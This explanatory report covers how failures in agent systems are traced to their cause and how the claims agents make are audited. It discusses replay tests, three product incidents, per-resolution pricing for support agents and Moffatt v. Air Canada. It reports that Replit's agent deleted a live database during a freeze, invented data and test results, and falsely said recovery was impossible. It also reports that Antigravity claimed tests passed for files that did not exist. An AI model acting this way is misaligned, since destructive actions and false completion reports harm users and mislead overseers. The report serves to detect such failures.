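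The results from *TRAJDEBUG* support this reading. At least two of its three annotators agreed on a usable label in 98.2% of 400 failed customer-service runs and 91.9% of 86 coding runs. Agreement is probably easier on customer-service tasks because a written policy and a database often determine the correct action. A single label may therefore be more reasonable for refund tasks than for open-ended research.

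Many failures involve both a mistake and a missed chance to catch it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In 72%, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label did in 37 of 88 Who&When runs. The labels may still be right, because the step where an error originates can differ from the step whose correction would have saved the run. The analysis had no second human reading, so these percentages depend on Claude's judgement.

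### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A developer can test whether a step caused a failure by restoring the run to just before that step, changing the action, and letting the system continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about how an agent's history caused its behaviour should rest on such tests. Someone who only reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it.

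The test can take a lot of computing. Models and tools often behave differently when a run is repeated, so one successful continuation may be luck. If a developer tried a correction at each of 30 steps and repeated each continuation five times, that would take 150 partial runs, or about as much computing as 75 complete runs. Testing only three suspected steps would reduce this to 15 partial runs, but the real cause could be a step the developer didn't test.

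TraceElephant's replay method takes this shortcut and another one. It selects up to three suspected steps, changes the input at each, and checks only the next three steps. The researchers stop there because randomness accumulates in longer continuations, and because many systems have design faults that would make the task fail anyway. The method therefore tests whether the agent behaves better just after the correction, whereas the Who&When definition requires the task to succeed.

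For the refund, such a short replay could confirm that the orchestrator now uses the right reference. But the payment service would return "accepted, queued" for either reference, so the next three steps might look the same in both versions. A full test would have to include the nightly processing. It would also need a copy of the payment service, because a replay on the live one could pay the customer by accident.

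It is easy to miss part of the earlier state when restoring it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and ran a fixed script from each, with tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. When they included it, all 24 cases matched the original run.

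Comparing restored copies only with each other would not have revealed this problem. Checking only for success would also have missed it, because the final result of the task was the same in every case. The experiment did not use a language model, so how much such differences affect real agents is unknown. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers, in which case developers have to compare success rates over repeated runs.

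*CARE* (2026) describes how to improve customer-service agents in production. Where feasible, it replays a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". The aim is to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool, which is a risk if a vendor forces every failure into a single category.

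### Looking up a claim, testing a cause

If the log is good enough, an auditor can attribute a claim without replaying the run. In the refund example, the subagent's trace was enough to identify which component wrote "refund issued". The auditor still has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, but doesn't have to estimate what would have happened in a different run.

The lookup needs a separate trace for each component, including what that component received. Systems can make the lookup easier by recording the source of each claim in advance, as a later section explains, but this would not establish why the refund failed.

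Failure attribution can also be easy when the environment records a reason. The payment database shows that the reference did not match, so the failure can be traced directly to the orchestrator's instruction. Even so, the claim that the right reference would have been enough is a counterfactual. The refund would still have failed if the card account had been closed.

Who&When contains an example of this difference. Wang and colleagues searched its 184 raw logs with a simple text-matching program and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had ended after a content filter stopped the orchestrator. The runtime then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The search shows where those answers came from without relying on a model's judgement, but it doesn't show why the runs failed. The human annotators mostly blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, and they could be right if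 that agent had already made a mistake that the orchestrator would not have fixed. To find out, someone would have to rerun those tasks without the filter.

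## What customers could establish: the Replit, Antigravity and Meta Muse cases

Every method for finding the step that caused a failure starts from a log of the run. A customer who doubts an agent's report may have only the conversation and whatever the agent changed. Three product cases show what a customer can establish from that evidence. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database and then said that nobody could restore it. Google's Antigravity reported passing tests for files that, according to its user, did not exist. Meta's assistant Muse handed some phone calls to human contractors.

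### Replit: a deleted database and a false claim about recovery

Replit's users build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app there and posted about it on X. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a unit test, an automatic check of one part of a program. He then reported that the agent had deleted the live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The company's own account, on SaaStr, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

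The evidence for these events varies in strength.

| Reported event | Source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the live database | Lemkin's posts and the agent's statements | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| The agent invented data and reports and made false statements about a unit test | Lemkin's posts | None in Masad's published response |
| The agent said that a rollback was impossible | Lemkin's posts | Masad said that the agent lacked the proper documentation |
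| A rollback was in fact possible | Lemkin's posts | Replit's public documentation described the feature |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent's own explanation | None |

The agent's account of the deletion changed during the conversation. According to Hackaday (2025), it first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something had cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. Later it admitted making changes without permission, and Hackaday attributes the deletion to a database push command. SaaStr describes an attempt to conceal the deletion, but the agent may not have connected the empty database with its own command.

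The order of events is also unclear. Fortune (2025) reports the agent's explanation that it panicked in response to empty queries. If the queries came back empty before the agent ran the destructive command, either the records were already gone or the queries had failed for another reason. A timestamped database log would show which of these happened, but screenshots of a chat can't.

The false claim about recovery could have made the loss permanent. In a post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because "it had destroyed all database versions". He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. This false completion claim was unusual because it reported destruction that never took place.

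Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim earlier. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, which also reverses database changes. Replit (2025) had added checkpoint previews two months before. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

His post attributes the claim to "Replit", but the agent wrote it, and the company said the opposite in its guide. The source matters a great deal to someone deciding which statement to believe. A later section discusses whether the company is legally responsible for both.

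Some of the press repeated the agent's claim as fact, much as the orchestrator in the refund example repeated "refund issued". Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost, the same day Fortune reported the recovery. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* also described the deletion as irrevocable. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, quotes an article that credits Replit. Both could be right if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature.

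Accounts of the invented records also differ. CPO Magazine mentions a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent added on its own. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, says that the agent fabricated them to cover the damage from the deletion. But Lemkin was already complaining about fake data on 17 July, before he reported the deletion, so at least that data can't have been made to cover the damage. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* more carefully presents the fake data and the false statements about the test as Lemkin's account.

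Replit knew things that Lemkin could not see in the chat. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which a customer can't check without knowing everything the runtime gives the model. The missing docs may explain why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version instead of saying it didn't know.

Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, agent access to the documentation, and a planning mode that makes no changes. Separate databases should prevent a similar deletion, and access to the documentation should make the agent's advice about recovery more accurate. Neither would help a customer check what an agent says about a unit test. SaaStr therefore also wants audit trails that cover every decision, code change and deployment by an agent.

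### Antigravity: passing tests for missing files

Antigravity is a Google product in which an agent proposes changes to a program's files and the user approves them in a viewer. A paying user filed *Antigravity bug* (2026) on Google's developer forum on 15 May 2026. It is one user's report, and Google had not replied in the thread a day later.

The viewer had shown changes to seven files, including two new test files. After the user clicked "Accept all", the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reported that it had "successfully implemented and verified" the feature and supplied test output in which every check passed. The user searched the computer for the two test files and found neither. Git, which stores the project's history, had no matching changes, and no project files except background logs had changed in the previous hour.

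The search for the files is the strongest evidence here. Git's history is weaker evidence because it contains only committed changes, and a file can exist on disk without being committed. The report also contradicts itself on a detail, stating that none of the seven changes reached the disk but quoting a message from the agent that the user had found part of one. This doesn't make the report's claim about the two missing files less credible, but outsiders can't confirm any of its account without the user's computer or Google's records.

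At least four components could have contributed.

| Component | Possible fault | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It invented the test output or ignored an error | The command it requested and the unedited result |
| File-writing tool | It replied "Created file" when the change was still waiting for approval | The tool's reply and the state of the disk at that moment |
| Approval button | It failed to write the accepted changes and showed no error | A log of the click and of each attempt to write |
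| Command tool | It ran the tests on a different copy of the project or returned wrong output | A log of commands kept by the computer itself |

The missing files and the reported test passes may have different causes. A faulty approval button could explain the missing files but not the test report. If the command tool worked on a temporary copy that contained the new files, the tests may have passed there. The agent's report would then be a false success but not an overclaim, because its trace would contain a pass. If the trace contains no test run, or one that ended in an error, the model made the result up.

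The agent's messages, a screenshot of the proposed changes and the disk were enough for the user to show that the claim was false, but not to attribute it to a component. Google may have the evidence needed to do that. The user supplied an identifier that Google's engineers could match to their session data, although it comes from an earlier crash in the same stretch of work. A signed record of the test command, which a later section describes, could have shown whether the tests ran, without the user needing Google's help.

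The user proposes that "Accept all" should return a list of which changes succeeded and which failed, and that the agent must check this list before it reports completion. This would catch a fault in the approval button, but a model could still invent test output, so the runtime would also have to show the user the original result of each test.

The same user reports two earlier false claims within five days. In one, the agent described a service that kept restarting as "active". In the other, three of six items that the agent said it had written were empty outlines. The user found both by checking independently. This suggests a recurring problem on that computer, but it doesn't show how often Antigravity users in general encounter it.

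### Muse: when a person did the work

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, on 8 September 2026. Muse can phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut, and then gives the user a transcript and a summary of the call. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta told its employees it had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". Muse could now hand a request to a trained contractor, who placed the call.

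The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report, says that Meta enabled the human concierge for half of its employees, who could opt out. Meta tested using people partly because businesses sometimes hung up when they recognised an AI caller. Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls* warns against treating the test as a hidden feature of all public Muse calls. Koebler found it unclear when or how often Muse passed a call to a person.

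Suppose Muse reports that a haircut is booked for Tuesday, but the salon has no such booking. If the AI made the call, it may have misheard the salon. If a contractor made the call, they may have written down the wrong day, or they may have written down the right day and a model got it wrong in the summary. Each error needs a different fix, and attributing the claim to "the agent" doesn't distinguish between them. An auditor needs to treat the contractor as a component, and to know which component made the call and which wrote the summary.

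One employee in the test, who had asked Muse to negotiate a bill with a cable company, complained that the transcript showed the human contractor making a racist reference. A Meta vice-president apologised and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta's projects again. If Meta had attributed the remark to the model, its engineers would have looked for a fault in the software while the contractor kept taking calls.

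Success rates also need to be attributed to human or AI callers. The vice-president wrote that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. A combined figure would hide how well the AI does on its own. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI* treats a Meta researcher's post about a successful call to customer service as evidence that Muse can work without human help. That conclusion may be right, but the post is weak evidence for it without a record of who placed the call, because Meta was testing human callers on half of its staff at about that time.

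Other companies have used people in similar ways. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, cites Google's 2019 figures for Duplex, its phone booking system. About a quarter of its calls started with a person, and 15% of those that started with the AI needed one later, so about 36% of all calls involved a person. Perplexity, whose shopping agent also had human support, didn't disclose how often people intervened.

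The Meta vice-president admitted that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and said the company had "rolled back this feature" for the time being. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts promised that the company would release the calling feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". The statement doesn't specify what users would learn, or when.

To protect their privacy, users have to know before the call whether a person will make it. Koebler quotes an employee's complaint that one tester shared information on the assumption that an AI would use it, and learned only afterwards that the caller was human. Attribution requires each transcript to show who spoke for the user. A general notice that people may place some calls would give users some warning but wouldn't tell them who made a particular booking. A user can phone the salon to check whether the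 booking exists, but only Meta and its contractor can establish who made the call.

### Asking the agent what happened

Lemkin and the Antigravity user each asked the agent to explain itself, which produced another claim. The runtime sends the model the conversation so far with the new question, and the model writes an answer. If the earlier commands and their results are still in that conversation, the answer may describe them correctly. The model has no separate record of why it wrote what it did, so its account of its motives is a reconstruction.

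A chatbot may apologise for something that never happened. AI Weirdness told ChatGPT that it had recommended a giraffe as a company's chief executive in an earlier conversation. ChatGPT apologised, although no such conversation had taken place. A coding agent usually has a real history to draw on, so its answers can be better, but the customer can't tell from the wording which parts are based on that history.

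Replit's agent admitted that it had deleted the database, which Masad confirmed, but it also claimed that nobody could restore the data, which the rollback disproved. The customer's questions can also shape the answer. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent made its admissions "when pushed", and Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin asked it for an apology letter to Replit's support staff. A model under this kind of pressure can easily infer that the user wants a confession.

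The Antigravity agent gave two inconsistent explanations. It said it had hallucinated the test output because the files did not exist. Then it said it lacked "visibility into why" its commands had produced successful output, which implies that the output came from the command tool. The user nevertheless based a list of three defects on the agent's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the list could lead Google's engineers to investigate the wrong component.

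People still treat AI agents' confessions as findings. In 2026, a founder posting as lifeof_jer reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted a company's live database and backups, then listed the safety rules it had broken. A reader can compare such a list with the agent's instructions and the log of its commands, but the list can't show why the agent broke the rules.

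In the refund example, the customer might ask the next day where the $240 is. The orchestrator has only the subagent's report of "refund issued", so it may answer that banks take a few days. If the customer insists that something went wrong, it may apologise for never having sent the request. Both answers would be false, though the second would sound more honest. The customer would learn more by asking for the payment reference and the time of the request, because the shop can use these to find the rejection in the payment database.

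## Paying per resolution: who decides that a support agent succeeded

Under outcome pricing, a business pays for each customer conversation that the vendor's system counts as resolved, so each completion claim is also a charge. The shop in the refund example may pay for thousands of resolutions a month, and the vendor both defines and counts them.

The vendors define a resolution mainly by what the customer writes, or doesn't write, after the agent's last answer. If the agent falsely reports a refund and the customer believes it, the customer has no reason to write back, so the vendor can charge for a resolution.

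### Fin's rule for customers who leave

Fin is a support agent from the company that traded as Intercom until May 2026. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports that the company then took the agent's name and kept "Intercom" for its customer service software. In September 2026, Fin cost $0.99 per outcome. Businesses that use it with another company's help desk also pay $49 a month, which covers their first 50 resolutions.

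A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". It is assumed if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", and 24 hours of silence count as an exit. Replies to a greeting don't count, and neither does a conversation that ends with an unanswered question from Fin. According to the pricing page, the business also pays when a customer is frustrated with an answer and leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the customer to a human.

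If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin takes the charge off the shop's bill, even in a later billing period. But this wording doesn't cover a customer who phones the shop or opens a new chat. If Fin replies in the new chat that banks take a few days, and the customer leaves again, the shop apparently pays for two resolutions even though the refund never arrived.

The shop may also pay when its own staff solve the problem. Suppose an employee sees the rejection the next morning, corrects the payment reference and tells the customer in the same chat. The chat still counts as a resolution by Fin, because Fin had given an answer and the customer had not asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, the user bosbeest objected to assuming resolutions this way. Intercom replied that it had wrongly said at one of its own events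 that an employee's reply after Fin's would cancel the charge.

The help page for Fin inside Intercom, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, contradicts itself on a related point. It says there is no charge if a customer asks for a human "at any point". But it later says that if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer goes silent without providing any, the business pays for a resolution.

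The other billable outcome in customer service is a Procedure handoff, in which Fin follows steps the business has configured and then passes the case on. If the shop sends all refunds above $200 to an employee, it pays $0.99 for each handoff and the employee still has to make the refund. The invoice is accurate in this case, because it lists only a handoff.

Buyers can open each conversation that led to a charge. Intercom also lists separate reports for assumed and confirmed resolutions, which show how much of the bill comes from conversations where the customer stopped replying. Neither pricing page describes a way to contest a charge when the customer never comes back.

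### Zendesk's check and Salesforce's three prices

Zendesk, which also sells customer service software, waits longer than Fin and checks the conversation. Under the tiers it introduced on 18 May 2026, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer. If the model finds that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, the conversation is a "Verified resolution" and the business pays. Otherwise it is a "Contained resolution". Contained resolutions are free, and so are conversations that a human had to finish.

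Some Zendesk agents have had a shorter wait. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the rules that preceded the tiers, says the check on advanced messaging agents runs two hours after the first message by default. Zendesk's *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage* shows that an older and a newer pricing model are both in use, so a buyer has to find out which one applies.

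The check can catch an answer that doesn't address the question, but not the rejected refund, because the model reads only the conversation. Advani's LLM judges were barely better than chance at spotting false success in similar text.

Zendesk's May change also affected the automated resolution rate, a figure that managers are likely to watch. The rate used to include only Verified resolutions and now includes Contained ones too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 400 of 1,000 conversations are Verified, 200 are Contained, and the other 400 went to humans or needed no real help, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60%, although neither the agent nor the bill has changed. The new rate conflicts with Zendesk's own marketing, in which the company argues that "a conversation that simply ends" is not a resolution and criticises companies that charge for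 one. Zendesk's billing does follow this principle.

Salesforce prices its Agentforce agents in several ways. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, or credits that the agent spends on each action. An action such as updating a customer record costs $0.10, a price Salesforce (2025) introduced in May 2025. The third option is $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, which CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* dates to July 2026.

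In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive, what counts as a resolution. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer went on to a human, the final feedback must be explicitly positive. If a chat customer stops replying, Salesforce counts a resolution once the two-hour session ends. On the phone, the limit is ten minutes.

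Salesforce advertises that it doesn't charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's rules, that is true only if the customer complains or asks for a human before leaving.

### The refund under five pricing rules

Suppose the customer gives the order number, reads that the shop has refunded the $240, and leaves without replying. The payment service rejects the refund that night. Ten days later the customer notices that the money is missing and writes to the shop.

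| Pricing rule | Charge when the customer leaves | After the complaint ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 after 24 hours | Deducted if the customer writes in the same conversation |
| Zendesk, per Verified resolution | One resolution after 72 hours, if the language model accepts the conversation | The description of the tiers mentions no deduction |
| Salesforce, per Help Agent resolution | $2 after two hours | Raje's rules mention no deduction |
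| Salesforce, per conversation | $2 | No change |
| Salesforce, per action | $0.30, if the agent took three actions | No change |

(Zendesk refers buyers to its sales staff for prices. Macha, another software vendor, reports $1.50 for a resolution bought in advance and $2 for one beyond the allowance.)

The shop would probably pay under all five rules. Under the Fin and Zendesk rules, the rejection is already in the payment database when the charge arises, but neither rule includes checking the database. The longer wait only gives the customer more time to complain, which helps little because a refund normally takes days to reach a card.

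A thank-you from the customer would not improve the evidence, because the customer would be thanking the agent for a refund that exists only in the agent's message. Fin would still record a confirmed resolution. Customer feedback is much better evidence when the customer can see the result immediately, as with a password reset. A shop could therefore reasonably accept silence as proof for some requests, but not for refunds.

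Under the last two rules in the table, the vendor charges for failed work but doesn't claim on the invoice that the work succeeded. "One conversation" and "three actions" are true even though the refund failed, so the shop has no reason to read them as evidence that the customer got the money.

### Which failures the vendor pays for

Outcome pricing shifts some risk to the vendor. Salesforce says Agentforce resolved 70% of the inquiries on its own help site. If a business with 10,000 conversations a month achieved the same rate, it would pay $14,000 at $2 per resolution, instead of $20,000 at $2 per conversation. Salesforce would bear the cost of running the agent in the other 3,000 conversations. It would also have a reason to improve the agent, because each additional resolution would earn it $2.

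However, the vendor mainly bears the risk of failures that show up in the conversation. Suppose the refund agent had noticed that the payment reference didn't match and had passed the customer to an employee. Fin and Zendesk would have charged nothing, and Salesforce would have charged only if the customer's final feedback was positive. The vendor therefore earns less when its agent admits a failure than when it falsely reports success. That doesn't show that any vendor exploits the difference, but a vendor that adjusts its agent to raise the resolution rate could encourage false reports without meaning to, much as training can when the grader sees only the final report.

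The vendors have a reasonable defence. Raje told Martin that fixed rules keep disputes to a minimum, and that Salesforce has "no visibility" into why a customer closes a tab. A vendor often can't know whether an answer helped, and a rule based on the final result would make the vendor's income depend on other companies' systems, such as the payment service. This defence is weaker for refunds, because the agent requested the refund through the payment service, and the shop could let the billing system check its status there. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects buyers and vendors to haggle over definitions.

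### An audit of 200 billed resolutions

Suppose the shop pays Fin for 10,000 resolutions a month, or $9,900 before any base fee. The shop picks 200 of them at random, and an employee checks each one against the shop's own systems, looking for the refund in the payment database or the new address in the order. If the agent only answered a question, the employee reads the conversation and contacts the customer if necessary. The employee finds that 14 of the 200 were unresolved.

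The estimated error rate is 14/200, or 7%. Its standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, runs from 4.2% to 11.4%.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4.2% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Unresolved conversations per month | 420 | 700 | 1,140 |
| Fees for them at $0.99 | $416 | $693 | $1,129 |
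| Fees for them at $2 | $840 | $1,400 | $2,280 |

The shop may not be able to claim the $693 back, because an unresolved conversation can still meet the vendor's definition of a resolution. Suppose that in 11 of the 14 cases the customer left without replying, and in the other three the customer wrote that the problem remained but the system counted a resolution anyway. Only those three are billing errors under Fin's rules, so the estimated rate of billing errors is 1.5% (interval 0.5% to 4.3%) and the recoverable fees are about $150 a month.

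The fees are also small compared with what customers may be owed. If one in ten of the 700 unresolved conversations concerned a missing $240 refund, customers would be owed $16,800 a month. The next section covers whether the shop is legally responsible for what its agent told them.

At five minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, the audit costs about $500, more than three times the fees the shop could recover for that month. The main reason to do it is to find the customers who are still waiting and the fault that affected them.

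How the shop draws the sample matters as much as its size. Drawing it from complaints would overstate the error rate and miss customers who haven't noticed an error yet. The employee should also wait until the payment service has processed its queue.

Missing records can also distort the result. Zendesk (2026) notes that some resolutions have no ticket number if the buyer has turned off tickets for AI conversations. If 20 of the 200 sampled conversations were missing and the other 180 included the 14 failures, the error rate in the sample could be from 7% to 17%. The buyer should turn these tickets on before the period it wants to audit.

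A sample of 800 would narrow the uncertainty to about 1.8 points either way but would take four times as long. Sampling assumed and confirmed resolutions separately might be more useful, because it would show whether the failures are concentrated among the silent customers. The vendor could fairly ask the shop to sample unbilled conversations too, since some may have helped the customer without earning the vendor a fee.

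### Contract terms for checking the bill

Some of what a buyer needs for such an audit already exists as a product feature or a stated policy, and a contract could make it an obligation.

| Term | Who already offers something similar | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every billed resolution | Zendesk lists the ticket number, type of automation and time. Sher describes how to find each billed conversation in Fin. | Drawing a random sample |
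| The reason for each classification | Zendesk shows the tier and the reason for it in the conversation overview. | Checking whether the vendor followed its own rule |
| Transcripts in a dispute | Salesforce offers transcripts, session counts and resolution figures, as Martin reports. | Contesting individual charges |
| Records that outlast the billing period | Zendesk keeps the list for up to two years. | Checking failures that surface late |
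| No charge if the customer returns | Fin deducts the charge within the same conversation. | Correcting some errors without an audit |
| Notice of new pricing | Zendesk gives 30 days' notice before it moves an account to its new pricing model. | Comparing results from before and after the change |

Buyers may have some room to negotiate. Mansfield, who writes for the consultancy UpperEdge, advises large companies to treat Salesforce's $2 rate and its minimum purchase of 1,000 resolutions as a starting point.

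The most useful contract term for the refund case would tie the charge to the environment state, making a refund conversation billable only once the payment service shows the refund as processed. The vendor would then wait one night and charge nothing for the rejected refund. For requests that change nothing in the shop's systems, such as questions about opening hours, the parties could keep the rule based on silence. The contract could also cancel the charge when a customer returns by phone or in a new chat. Fin's and Zendesk's help pages and Raje's account of the Help Agent contain no such terms.

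A buyer also needs a rule for turning a sample into a credit, since correcting only the 14 charges in the sample would return $13.86. AWS's marketplace listing for Zendesk describes all fees as non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, so a credit may not be available unless the contract provides for one. The shop and the vendor might agree on a credit whenever the error rate exceeds 5%, but a sample of 200 would contain 14 or more errors about 13% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5%. The contract should therefore specify whether to use the estimate or the low end of the interval. If the sample were typical of the whole quarter, the credit for all unresolved conversations would be $2,079 based on the estimate and about $1,250 based on the low end.

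The contract should also include the definition, because a vendor can rewrite a help page. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It has announced no change to Fin's billing rules, but a shop that relies on Fin's deduction for returning customers would be safer with that rule in its contract before Salesforce takes over.

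## Who answers to the customer: Moffatt v. Air Canada and the rules on evidence

The contract terms in the previous section concern only the shop and its vendor, so the customer waiting for $240 will complain to the shop. The shop may reply that its software made the mistake. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about a refund.

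### The chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim for 880 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight at a bereavement fare, a reduced fare for travel after a death in the immediate family. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no such requests after the trip.

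Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduction well within the 90 days, and got no refund. Moffatt later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also cover anything its staff say on the telephone. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not put it that way. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot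 or a static page.

He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. The airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The last column applies them to the refund example.

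| Element | Moffatt | The $240 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | An airline owes one to its passenger as a consumer | The shop has a similar relationship with its customer |
| Untrue or misleading statement | Passengers can claim the reduced fare after the trip | The shop has refunded the $240 |
| Negligence | The airline did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate | No component checked the payment database |
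| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another | The customer can't look into the payment database |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt paid full fares for a trip they would not otherwise have taken at that price | Uncertain, as discussed below |

Moffatt used a screenshot to prove that the chatbot had made the statement. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt didn't need any. The tribunal didn't mention in its decision who built the chatbot or whether it ran on a language model, because neither would have changed the result.

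The airline's missing documents did affect the result. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff without providing them, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. It also denied Moffatt's figures without giving its own bereavement fare. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because it would not have helped its case. He accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

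Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, because two of its totals are each off by $10.)

Courts may give the decision little weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The main conclusion is still easy to defend, because a company, unlike a customer, chooses to put a chatbot on its website and can test it.

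### What the customer could claim for the missing $240

The misrepresentation claim that succeeded in Moffatt is poorly suited to recovering the $240 itself. Damages for misrepresentation put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement. A truthful message would not have prevented the rejection, so the false one did not cause the customer to lose the $240. The customer is owed that money because of the sale and the return, whether or not the agent wrote anything.

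The false message could cause other losses. The customer might spend the expected money and incur an overdraft charge, or miss a deadline for disputing the card payment. The message is also useful evidence that the shop's own system had approved the refund.

To claim the $240, the customer needs proof of the return, a copy of the message and a bank statement showing no refund. The shop is in the best position to show whether it paid. If it insists that it did but produces no payment record, or offers only the status "completed" in its place, an adjudicator could draw an adverse inference, as Rivers did about the fare.

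The customer doesn't need to know whether the orchestrator or the subagent first claimed the refund was done. Tracing the claim to a component might even hurt the customer's case if it led to an argument about a company the customer has never dealt with.

Air Canada's chatbot only gave advice. If a refund agent sent the customer $2,400 or cancelled the wrong order, the decision's rule about information on a website would not settle who bears the loss. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but didn't specify what would have been enough. A shop that compares every refund message with the payment database would have a better defence against a negligence claim than one that never does.

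Rivers's reasoning would make Replit responsible for both its guide to rollbacks and its agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. But Lemkin's rollback worked, so the false claim alone may have caused little loss. Courts may also treat a business customer differently from an airline passenger.

### Recovering the loss from suppliers

The shop's own loss consists of the staff time spent on the complaint, the vendor's fee and any compensation for the delay. If the customer sued, the shop might also have to pay interest and fees, which came to $161.14 for Air Canada. The $240 isn't part of the loss, because the shop owed it anyway and it never left the shop's account. The shop would lose that amount if, for example, the agent had sent the refund to a stranger and the shop had to pay again.

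A shop is unlikely to sue over one such case, but the same fault may affect hundreds of refunds. Whether the shop can recover anything depends mainly on its contracts. The table lists the questions likely to arise in a dispute at each point in the chain.

| Claim | Main question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against shop | Did the customer receive the money owed? | The return, the message and the payment record |
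| Shop against agent vendor | Did the error arise in the vendor's system, and did the vendor promise to prevent it? | The orchestrator's trace, including the order data it received |
| Agent vendor against model developer | Did the model fall short of something the developer had promised? | The model's full input and output |
| Shop against payment service | Did the service process the request as agreed? | The request, the reply and any notice of the rejection |

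The payment service has the simplest defence, since its reply was accurate and the reference was wrong. The shop would have a better case if the service had agreed to notify it of each rejection and had failed to.

The shop has to show where the wrong reference came from if it makes a claim against the vendor. The vendor can blame the shop's data if the order system supplied only the old reference, so the shop needs a trace that includes the orchestrator's input.

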